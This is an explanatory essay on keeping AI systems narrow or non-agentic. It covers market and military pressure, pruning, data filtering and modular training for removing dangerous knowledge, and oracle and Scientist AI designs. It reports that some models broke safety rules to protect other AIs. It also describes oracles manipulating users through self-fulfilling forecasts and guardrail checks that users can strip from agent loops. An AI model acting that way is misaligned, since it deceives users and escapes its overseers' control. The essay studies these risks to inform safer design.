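Some businesses profit from selling narrow predictions. The American company FICO sells credit scores, three-digit numbers whose one purpose for decades has been to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. In its 2024 financial year, FICO made a profit of about $513 million on revenue of $1.7 billion, and more than half of that revenue came from scores.

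FICO's position depends on lenders and investors wanting to use the same number. A competitor can't take those customers just by adding an agent, so very little business would move in the two-company game. The score also doesn't keep people in charge of lending, because many banks feed it into automatic rules. FICO has kept the score, its most profitable product, narrow, but it also sells separate software for automating lending decisions.

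A company can also stay narrow by selling to developers and users of agents instead of competing with them, as Boltz does with its protein models. The company then earns more as agents spread. This protects the narrow product but gives the company no reason to keep agents from using it.

### When the buyer wants autonomy

Armed forces have a stronger reason than most customers to remove people from decisions, because an enemy may act first while they wait for human approval. US policy doesn't require a human to approve every strike. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

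In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would make the requirement more specific. It would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology, so it would regulate the removal of human approval but not prevent it.

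Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a powerful buyer can cut off a supplier that insists on limits. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that Anthropic accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March he declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a supply chain risk. The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

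Anthropic challenged two designations in court. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against the government on one in August, finding that it had wanted to make an example of the company. In September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the military might not be able to depend on Claude, given the limits Anthropic had built into it and the ongoing contract dispute. The dissenting judge thought that openly enforcing restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers.

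Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argues that the full court will probably rehear the case. Anthropic warned in its request that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

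In the two-company game, a buyer like this makes being left behind more damaging. Anthropic lost the customer and then had to contest a label that also restricted what defence contractors could use for Pentagon work. It still kept its limits, so a company with many other customers could resist the pressure. A supplier that sold only to the military would have found it much harder to refuse.

The military's demand for autonomy is growing. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders have set deadlines for establishing it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI could select targets faster than people can check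 them. A commander who approved every strike could then still have little control over them.

### Markets without a finishing line

In the race model, the first team to finish takes the whole prize. A war or a sudden leap in AI capability might come close to this, but most markets don't. Several companies sell coding agents, and a hospital that buys one company's diagnostic software this year can buy another's next year.

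Companies that expect to keep competing have more reason to hold back. In the original two-company game, suppose each company sells only advice as long as the other does, and switches permanently to autonomous systems once the other switches. The first to switch gains $20 million in the first year, then loses $10 million every year after. By the fourth year it is worse off than if it had never switched. This threat deters switching only if the other company would notice quickly and neither is desperate for money.

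*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race game based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done. However, those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A company's board might behave differently, but the result suggests that an informal agreement to hold back is most likely to break when one company falls far behind.

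Precautions can also win customers, whereas in the race model they only slow a team down. This only works if buyers can tell careful companies from careless ones before an accident, for example from published safety records or independent tests. Even then, they may choose a careful agent over a tool, as Waymo's passengers do. An insurer that wants a safe product might prefer a well-tested agent to a program that leaves all the work to the insurer's clerks.

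## Whether a model can be trained or cut down to stay narrow

A company that resists competitive pressure and decides to sell only a narrow product still has to build a good one. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaFold, which it trained only on data about molecules. In many other fields, the most capable models are general. A company that wants a program as good at Python as Claude, but useless at everything else, could train a new model on Python alone or remove a general model's other abilities. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried both approaches on small networks and small language models. Training on narrow data sometimes failed to teach the narrow skill, and removing parts of a model didn't cleanly separate one skill from another.

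### A skill built from simpler skills

Their test of narrow training uses parity, which is whether a set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each puzzle is a string of digits with a few switches at the front. Each switch stands for certain positions in the string, and the network has to learn from examples which ones. If several switches are on, it must count the 1s in all their positions together.

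Suppose the string is 1 0 1 1 0 1, switch A stands for positions 1 and 4, and switch B stands for positions 2 and 6.

| Switches on | Digits that count | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | Even |
| B | 0, 1 | 1 | Odd |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | Odd |

A network that can already do the first two puzzles can combine their answers to get the third, because an even number plus an odd number is odd.

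In the experiment, the string had 64 digits, and each of the four switches corresponded to four of them. The composite skill was to answer correctly with all four switches on, which meant finding the parity of 16 digits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on a mixture of the composite puzzle and the four single-switch puzzles, and 27 learned the composite skill. Those 27 typically needed fewer than 200 million examples, only a fifth of which were composite puzzles. Another 40 networks were trained on the composite puzzle alone, and none learned it within two billion examples.

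Narrow training failed here because partial progress on parity doesn't improve accuracy. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, and a network that has found 15 of the right ones still gets only half of its answers right, the same as guessing. A single switch has only about 635,000 possible sets of four positions, and once a network has learned all four switches, it only has to combine their answers. Networks with two internal layers learned the composite skill faster and more often than networks with one (27 out of 40 against 19), probably because the first layer can work out the simple answers and the second combine them.

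If valuable real-world skills have this structure, a developer may have to train a model broadly even to sell a narrow product. For instance, a program that fixes software bugs has to understand a customer's complaint in ordinary English, so training it only on code might make it worse at fixing bugs. This could be part of why general models do so well at specialised work.

Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that they don't know how strong the effect is elsewhere. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Most real tasks also reward partial progress. For example, a forecaster who gets tomorrow's temperature nearly right does better than one who is off by ten degrees.

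The successful networks' training was also broad only in a limited sense, since it covered only the four skills that the composite skill required. This supports teaching a model the component skills, which a developer might do without training on the whole internet, but nobody has a list of the component skills of good software engineering.

Narrow training can work for a small, well-defined job. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that only analyses how beams behave under load. It has 37.5 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and it can't discuss anything else. But its makers trained it on examples from validated engineering calculations, so existing software could presumably do the same work. A developer who wants a system to beat every human expert usually has no such software to generate training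 examples.

### Cutting a general model down

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network. A part might be one neuron, a unit that combines many numbers into one, along with the weights that lead into and out of it. To choose what to delete, Michaud and colleagues give each part g an ablation score. They run the network on examples of the task they want to keep, with and without the part, and measure how much the average error changes:

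s(g) = | average error without g − average error of the whole network |

Suppose the average error is normally 0.50. If it rises to 0.51 without one neuron and to 0.80 without another, their scores are 0.01 and 0.30, so the researchers would remove the first neuron before the second. Testing every part of a language model this way would take too long, so for those models the researchers estimated the scores from how the error responds to small changes in the weights.

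Pruning would be an easy way to narrow a model if each skill had its own neurons. To test this, researchers trained networks on two separate families of parity puzzles, then tried to keep one skill and delete the other. They pruned as heavily as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill with a little retraining. Often they could then recover some of the unwanted skill too. The degree of entanglement between the two skills varied a lot between networks, even when only the random starting weights differed.

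An extra stage of training with a penalty known as the group lasso helped to separate the skills. During this stage the network tries to minimise its error plus

λ × Σ_g √(Σ_i w_i²)

where the w_i are the weights in part g and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16) = 5 to the sum. If the penalty used the squares without the square root, it would push less and less as the weights shrank, and would leave many neurons small but still working. With the square root the push stays constant, so a neuron that contributes too little shrinks all the way to zero. After training like this on the wanted puzzles alone, Michaud and colleagues could prune more of the network, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

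Distillation is another way to get a skill into a small model. A large "teacher" model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a small "student" learns to reproduce those probabilities. If the teacher assigns a 70% probability to "return" as the next word in a program and 20% to "print", the student learns more from those numbers than from only the word that came next.

The researchers compared these methods on recognising handwritten even digits, counting how many neurons and examples each needed to reach 97% accuracy. Pruning a larger network beat both distillation and training from scratch. It was also the only method that reliably produced an accurate network with fewer than 25 internal neurons.

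They then tried to make small language models that predict the next token in Python files. They pruned a general model from Meta with about a billion parameters and retrained it briefly on Python. They also trained models from scratch, with and without a larger Meta model as a teacher. For a given size and amount of Python data, the pruned models made substantially smaller errors than those trained from scratch. The group lasso was less useful here, since pruning without it and then retraining was more efficient.

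This comparison gave pruning a large advantage because it didn't count the text that Meta had already used to train the general model. Leaving that text out is reasonable from a customer's point of view, since Meta has already paid for the training and anyone can download such a model. But the cheapest way to get a narrow model then depends on somebody continuing to train general ones.

More surprisingly, after moderate retraining, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts with the lowest scores. If the general model had contained one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, choosing carefully should have helped. Either Python skill is spread throughout the network or the scores are too crude to find it, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might do better. In either case, much of the pruned model's performance comes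 from the retraining.

They also didn't measure what the pruned models could do outside Python. A model that has lost half its neurons and still predicts Python well may also have kept much of its French and history. The experiment shows how to make a small model that is good at one thing, which is what most customers would pay for, but it doesn't show whether that model is narrow.

### What survives the cuts

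Most research on pruning aims to save money, so it counts as a success when a model keeps its other skills. *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to prepare a model for medicine or law that is designed to protect the weights that matter for general language ability. It protects them because a hospital may want one model to answer questions, summarise records and draw inferences from those records.

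*Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to prune a general model for a particular combination of language, subject and task, such as summarising legal documents in Korean. The method deletes a neuron only if it is irrelevant to all three. Removing a quarter of a 70-billion-parameter model lowered its average score on three general tests from 82% to 63%. Other pruning methods led to much lower scores, and the researchers count 63% as a success, but it is disappointingly high for someone who wants a narrow model.

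The best evidence on how skills disappear comes from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model released in 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran the model on 25 examples for each subject, kept the half of the experts that contributed most to its answers, and deleted the rest.

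The table gives percentage scores for the full model and three half-size versions. In the computer task, the model has to carry out jobs on an operating system by issuing commands and reading the results.

| Experts chosen for | Maths | Coding | Science | Medicine | Finance | Computer task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 82.1 | 40.5 |
| Maths | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
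| Coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 53.0 | 16.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 4.2 |

Each version did about as well as the full model at its own subject and worse at the others. They were still far from narrow. The maths version solved 46% of the coding problems, and the science version would have passed many medical exams. (Guessing accounts for part of the scores in science, medicine and finance, where the tests are multiple-choice.)

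The score on the computer task, the only agentic test in the table, fell the most. The maths version kept all of its mathematical skill but lost more than 90% of its score on this test. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to keep a model's expertise and remove its ability to act.

A developer can also cut a model down into a compact agent. When Dong and colleagues chose experts using examples of the computer task, the half-size model scored 37.9, almost as much as the full one. DeepSeek-V3, a related model, improved from 33.3 to 37.1 after the same treatment. More customers would probably want a compact agent than a math model that can't use a computer.

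The loss may also come from errors adding up over long tasks, since one badly formatted command can spoil the rest. Deleting half of the experts at random left a score of 7.6, close to the scores of the maths and science versions. Dong and colleagues also didn't retrain their models after pruning. In the parity experiments, a little retraining often restored skills that seemed lost, but nobody has yet reported whether retraining on a few examples of computer use would do the same here.

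Choosing what to delete mattered far more for DeepSeek-R1 than for the Python models. With half of its experts removed, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 66.6 across eight tests when the experts were chosen carefully and 17.4 when they were chosen at random. It was not retrained afterwards, which probably explains part of the contrast with the Python models, since retraining can make up for a bad choice. Experts also seem to be more specialised than neurons. When the researchers removed only the experts that mattered for science and not for maths or coding, the science score fell by 12 points, while the maths and coding scores changed by about two. Models built from experts may therefore be easier to narrow, although their designers chose this structure to save computing.

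### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A developer can leave material about a skill out of a model's training data instead of removing the skill from the finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with text about biology that could help people cause harm as well as cure disease. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. A simple program searched every document for words from a list, and in one version a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the total computing. The models trained on filtered data did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability, but no better than chance on a demanding test of the missing knowledge.

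Deleting whole documents is crude, because a travel guide may contain just one paragraph about malaria. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to produce models that knew biology but not medicine, which was a harmless stand-in for subjects that developers might want to remove. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

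The effect grew stronger as the models got larger. This matters because a safeguard that worked only on small models would be of little use to the companies that build the largest ones. Rathi and Radford say that most of these companies already do some basic filtering.

Developers of biology models have used the same approach. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the makers of Evo 2, the genome model in NVIDIA's toolkit, left viruses that can infect human cells out of its training data, which made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* lists similar exclusions from the original Evo and from an open version of the protein model ESM3. It also mentions that AlphaFold 3's website blocks predictions for certain viral proteins, but this block does not limit the model itself.

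*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested the idea systematically. Protein models trained without viral proteins were substantially worse at three kinds of prediction about them, and the gap widened as the models got larger. Their performance on other proteins mostly held up. Training on some viral families also didn't readily improve performance on others, unlike the broad transfer that makes general models so useful.

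Models trained on data with a subject filtered out are generally much harder to teach that subject than models that first learned it and then had extra training to suppress it. But someone with the weights and enough of the missing data can still teach it to a filtered model, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* concludes that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself. Developers may also need to control access to the model or to the data.

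A model can use knowledge missing from its training data if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models an open-book exam, with a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models did well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore work on the missing subject whenever the search found a suitable page. The researchers reply that a person could run the same search, so the model might add little danger. That is a fair point about misuse, but the weights still don't determine the range of jobs a model can do, because whoever builds the scaffold can add the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit in this, since a company could connect a sensitive database for trusted customers only.

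These models lack a few subjects but are otherwise about as broad as ordinary language models. Filtering works when a developer can name the few subjects to remove. To make a Python specialist by filtering, the developer would have to remove nearly everything else, including some of the simpler skills that writing Python may depend on.

### Putting knowledge where it can be removed

Filters miss some of what they are meant to remove, and a company that wants to sell five models with different limits has to train five models. Gradient routing is meant to avoid both problems by controlling where a network stores what it learns.

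In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights, and any weight may change. With gradient routing, examples about a chosen subject mainly change a small set of reserved weights, which the developer deletes after training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method and used it to remove virology from a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. The model's errors rose much more on virology than on ordinary text.

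In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and applied it to biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 internal neurons. They then trained the model differently depending on the article.

1. If the article is about biology, the whole network tries to predict it, but only the reserved weights change.
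2. If the article clearly belongs to another subject, the network has to predict it with the reserved weights switched off, and only the other weights change.
3. If the label is uncertain, training proceeds as usual and any weight may change.
4. At the end, the developer sets all of the reserved weights to zero.

Some of the uncertain articles in the third step will contain biology, which could leak into the rest of the network. But once the reserved weights have started to specialise, unlabelled biology tends to change them more than it changes the other weights. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, from which they wanted to remove the Spanish. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million Spanish tokens.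 In the Wikipedia model, at the same level of general ability, the method removed more biology than filtering did, but it took about 5% more computing.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their models have a large core and one small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The output of a layer is

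h = E_core(x) + Σ_i m_i × E_i(x)

where x is the input, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Four switches allow 16 combinations, so a company could train one model and give a hospital the virology module without the cybersecurity one. The models performed about as well as separately filtered ones, and producing five versions took a fifth of the computing. This held in models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters.

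Modules also work better when labels are missing. When half of the training data was unlabeled, filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while models with modules did only as well as one 60% of the way through. Much of this remaining ability is probably a general command of English, which helps with any subject.

Roland and colleagues don't know whether the method will work on the largest models, or what happens when a developer later tunes the model to follow instructions. They also warn that some skills overlap too much to separate.

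The limit is also easy to reverse, and this commercial weakness matters at least as much. The company that trains the model keeps all of the modules and can restore a missing skill by changing a 0 to a 1. If a competitor starts selling a broader product, the company can match it in an afternoon. A filtered model would need more training to regain the skill. Releasing the weights after deleting some modules would make the limit harder to reverse, but only for that copy.

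### Planning ability and outside callers

These filtering and routing experiments all removed a subject or a language, and none was designed to remove the ability to plan. A model that knows no virology can still break a job into steps, write a program and keep going after a mistake, so it could be a good agent in every other field.

Planning would also be much harder to filter out of training data, because it appears in recipes, novels, court judgments and discussions of broken software. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, than for general tendencies, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Attempts to filter out toxic text support this, because the resulting models haven't been consistently harder to provoke into toxic output. Goal-directed behaviour is probably closer to a general tendency like toxicity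 than to a body of precise facts like virology. The drop in DeepSeek-R1's score on the computer task, a side effect of an attempt to save memory, is the best sign so far that a developer could separate expertise from agency.

Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of specialised circuits or gets its intelligence mostly from a single method that it applies to everything. The answer affects how far such a separation could go. If the model is a collection of circuits, developers should eventually be able to copy out the few that a job needs. If it relies mostly on one method, a narrow model as strong as the general one may be impossible to make. DeepSeek-R1's experts are weak evidence for the first view, and the random pruning of the Python model is weak evidence for the second. The answer could also differ between subjects, as the contrast between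 mathematics and weather forecasting suggests.

Even a perfectly narrow model can become part of a broader system, as the protein models did when general agents began to call them. If a developer retrained the maths version of DeepSeek-R1 until it could only do mathematics, an agent could still send it calculations and issue the computer commands itself.

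## Designs meant to be powerful without acting

Some researchers try to limit a model's agency instead of removing knowledge from it. Their designs could contain knowledge of subjects from protein folding to tax law but would have no goals of their own, or no way to pursue them.

A simple test for these designs, drawn from Jaan Tallinn's old objection to tool AI, is whether the combined system stays non-agentic when a customer adds a loop that carries out each answer and asks for the next.

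### Oracles

An oracle is an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). An oracle's owners could keep its computer off the internet, reset it after each question or allow only short answers, to stop it from pursuing anything else. The paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

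The weak point of an oracle, which only answers questions, is that people act on its answers. An oracle with a goal in the outside world could pursue it by choosing what to tell its users, and a very persuasive one might talk them into connecting it to the internet. Even an oracle with no such goal would give great power to whoever asked the questions, as Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014).

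Training an oracle to be accurate can also go wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI built to maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable. Suppose savers ask an oracle how likely their bank is to fail this year. If it answers 2%, they stay calm and the true chance is 2%. If it answers 99.9%, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 99.9%. Both answers are accurate. A common way to score forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability q and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty for an accurate forecast is then

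q × (1 − q)

The penalty is about 0.02 for the calming answer and 0.001 for the alarming one, so training that minimised the penalty in real use would favour an oracle that causes the bank run.

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed two remedies in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). One is the counterfactual oracle, in which a device randomly hides some answers from all readers. A computer later scores the hidden answers against what happened, and training uses only those scores. Influencing readers can't raise the oracle's score, because nobody reads the answers that are scored. The oracle would therefore give the bank a 2% chance of failing. This method works only for questions whose answers can be checked later.

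A low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list that people wrote in advance. Choosing one of eight answers conveys only three bits of information, too little to encode a persuasive speech or a hidden computer program.

Neither oracle passes the loop test. A trading firm could ask the counterfactual oracle every minute which of 500 shares will rise most in the next minute, and have a program buy that share. The erased answers would be easy to score because share prices are public. Limiting the other oracle to a short list of answers doesn't prevent this kind of use either. A chess player chooses from about 30 legal moves each turn, and 40 such choices in a row can beat a grandmaster. Both designs usefully remove an oracle's reason to manipulate its users, but a customer can still supply a goal by running the oracle in a loop.

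### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described Comprehensive AI Services, in which many systems each do one bounded job. He doubted that anyone would need a single all-purpose agent. A service receives a task with limits on time and resources, returns a result and stops. One service might design an engine part, another check it for flaws and a third estimate what it would cost to make. Some services develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover every kind of work. People decide what to ask for and which results to use.

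Nothing in this arrangement needs a goal that lasts beyond a single task. Drexler also explained how to get advice without manipulation. If developers reward an advisory service whenever its clients do well, it may learn to pressure them into accepting its plans. If they instead score each plan by how well it would work once accepted, being persuasive does not raise the service's score.

The main criticism of this picture is that one integrated agent would be more efficient, as Gwern's argument also implies. Suppose somebody opening a restaurant uses separate services to find premises, plan the menu and order equipment. If the lease bans gas cookers, someone has to notice that the ban matters and pass it on to the other services. An agent that handled the whole job could take account of the ban when it planned the menu.

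Drexler replied that a general agent would add little value, because if services can develop any new service people want, customers can already get whatever the agent offers. He didn't think broad knowledge was dangerous in itself, so services could share a large store of it, including the terms of the lease. People wouldn't have to approve every step of research and could concentrate on deciding which results to use. This is a good answer to the worry that services would leave some jobs undone. It is less convincing about cost, because someone still has to pay for the coordination.

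By 2026 companies were dividing up work much as Drexler expected, but they often used general models for the individual tasks. Jarred Sumner's rewrite of Bun used separate agents for writing, reviewing and correcting code, all running on Claude. Biologists use specialised protein models as services, but a general agent now often selects which one to call.

A collection of services fails the loop test too. A customer can get the next step from a planning service, send it to a service that carries it out, and return the result to the planner. Drexler accepted that people could build agents from services, and argued that a well-prepared world could use equally advanced security services to restrain dangerous agents. His report is more useful for forecasting what industry might find convenient than for preventing agents.

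### Scientist AI

Much of the work on oracles is about how to contain an AI that may already have goals. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian deep learning pioneer, wants to train one that never acquires them. His 2025 proposal, Scientist AI, has one part that suggests theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal that June, now calls these parts the Explainer and the Predictor.

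Scientist AI takes a statement, with any relevant context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the system returns 0.05.

For harder questions, the Predictor can average over explanations that the Explainer suggests. Suppose a city asks whether a bridge will have to close next year, and the Explainer suggests hidden corrosion as a possible cause. The Predictor puts the chance of corrosion at 20%. It estimates a 60% chance of closure with corrosion and 5% without it. The answer is

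0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16

An engineer who doubts the 16% can see that it depends mostly on the corrosion estimate, and can send someone to inspect the bridge.

### Keeping goals out of the training

A language model learns to continue human text, so it may pick up the drives and deceptions in that text. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests this could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs, even though doing so did not help achieve their users' goals.

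LawZero addresses this problem by relabeling the training data, which it calls contextualization. It labels direct measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code as facts, and everything else as claims that somebody made. If a website claims that a diet cures cancer, the data record that the website made the claim but leave open whether the diet works. The training rewards the Predictor for explaining why people make such claims, not for making them itself.

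A system trained this way might still learn to steer events. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose. To prevent this, LawZero requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in the training can depend on what the Predictor's answers cause. Developers train it on a fixed dataset, never reward it for results in the world, and don't choose between versions by how accurate their predictions were in use. People can still ask the Predictor about the consequences of an action.

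*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea a mathematical form. Its condition is roughly that if two futures are equally likely beforehand, swapping them should make no difference. Suppose a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn, and the Predictor's forecasts influence which way it goes. A Predictor that meets the condition can't push the marker towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to push equally towards −5. But it could push the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the condition doesn't rule out every kind of steering. Bengio and colleagues also admit it is hard to test from outside whether a training process meets the condition.

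### The proof and what it assumes

The same paper proves an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm too far even with a safety check on its answers. The proof starts from all the networks that random starting weights could produce and sorts them into bands by how far their answers are from the honest ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous networks in any band, and let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then

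chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. It is hard to show that both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and that C should be modest because nothing in the training encourages those mistakes. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Tests could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but tests alone couldn't confirm that it is right.

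Their illustration is a mental-health chatbot whose messages the Predictor checks. Suppose serious harm requires the Predictor to wrongly pass 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of the networks in a band would make any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the proof doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. But a real network's mistakes often have a common cause. If one blind spot, such as rating flattery as harmless, produced all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be as high as 1%. The design's safety therefore depends heavily on how closely its mistakes are related, which can only be determined by experiment.

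The proof covers hidden goals in a single Predictor. It does not cover ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or any agent that someone builds on top of a Predictor.

### A check on other agents

LawZero also wants to use the Predictor as a guardrail that can block an answer or an action. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to cause a harm the designers have listed, and the software around the Predictor would block the patch if the risk were too high.

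When the system checks one of its own answers, it compares the chance of harm if it releases the answer with the chance if it doesn't. Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The system withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ α

where α is a limit that the designers choose. Suppose α is 1. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 50% to 55% adds only 0.2 and gets through, although it adds more harm on average. The rule is therefore strict about making rare disasters more likely but can be lenient when the danger is already high.

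Small risks can also accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.5 would all pass, but if their effects add up, they would raise a 0.1% risk to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would also need a limit on the total.

The rule assumes that doing nothing is safe. Withholding an answer is usually safe, but blocking the next command to a car on a motorway could cause a crash. An agent's guardrail would need a cautious fallback, such as slowing down and pulling over. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that the guardrail must also be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so a small, cheap Predictor couldn't supervise the strongest agents.

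Other researchers have tested guardrails that forecast consequences, though not LawZero's. *SafePred* (2026) describes one for agents that operate computers. It correctly labelled 90.6% of the agents' steps as safe or unsafe, compared with 89.5% for the best alternative that didn't forecast. It also wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) covers similar guardrails in digital workflows and simulated household tasks, and concludes that they don't always improve safety. The measured advantage of forecasting consequences is small so far, though it may be much larger with a better forecaster.

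### How a predictor could become an agent

Bengio and colleagues discuss several ways agency could appear unintentionally or through how people use the system. The table combines those in the 2025 and 2026 papers.

| Source of agency | Proposed safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human text teaches human goals | Record most text as something somebody said | LawZero has set requirements for the relabelling but hasn't published a finished method |
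| Training rewards the effects of answers | Use fixed data and no feedback from use | Outsiders can't easily verify it |
| Several self-fulfilling predictions are all correct | Ask about a world the AI can't affect, or choose by published rules | People have to choose good rules |
| A user asks for a plan | Check the plan for likely harm | The plan may exploit a gap in the definition of harm |
| A goal-seeking process forms inside the network | Require explanations in words, with consistent probabilities | Some of the network's internal information may not translate into words |
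| A user runs the system in a loop | Check each step, and regulate use | The user may be able to remove the check |

The loop in the last row works especially well with an accurate Predictor. Suppose a salesperson's software writes 50 versions of an email and asks the Predictor how likely each is to make the customer sign. The software sends the version with the highest probability, adds the customer's reply to the context and repeats the process. At each step it chooses

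a\* = argmax Q(goal | do(a))

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and do(a) means that the software takes action a. The Predictor has no memory between questions, but the software can keep a record and include it each time. The system as a whole is an agent, and better predictions make it a more effective one.

LawZero acknowledges in its 2026 paper that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the Predictor in an agentic system. It aims to put any goals in ordinary code that people can read, where an auditor could find, for example, a line telling the software to maximise sales. This is an improvement over a goal hidden in billions of weights, but it also makes the safety check easier to remove, because the check is in the surrounding code too. LawZero can apply the check to every question if it runs the model on its own computers, but a customer with a copy of the weights could leave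 the check out.

### What LawZero has built

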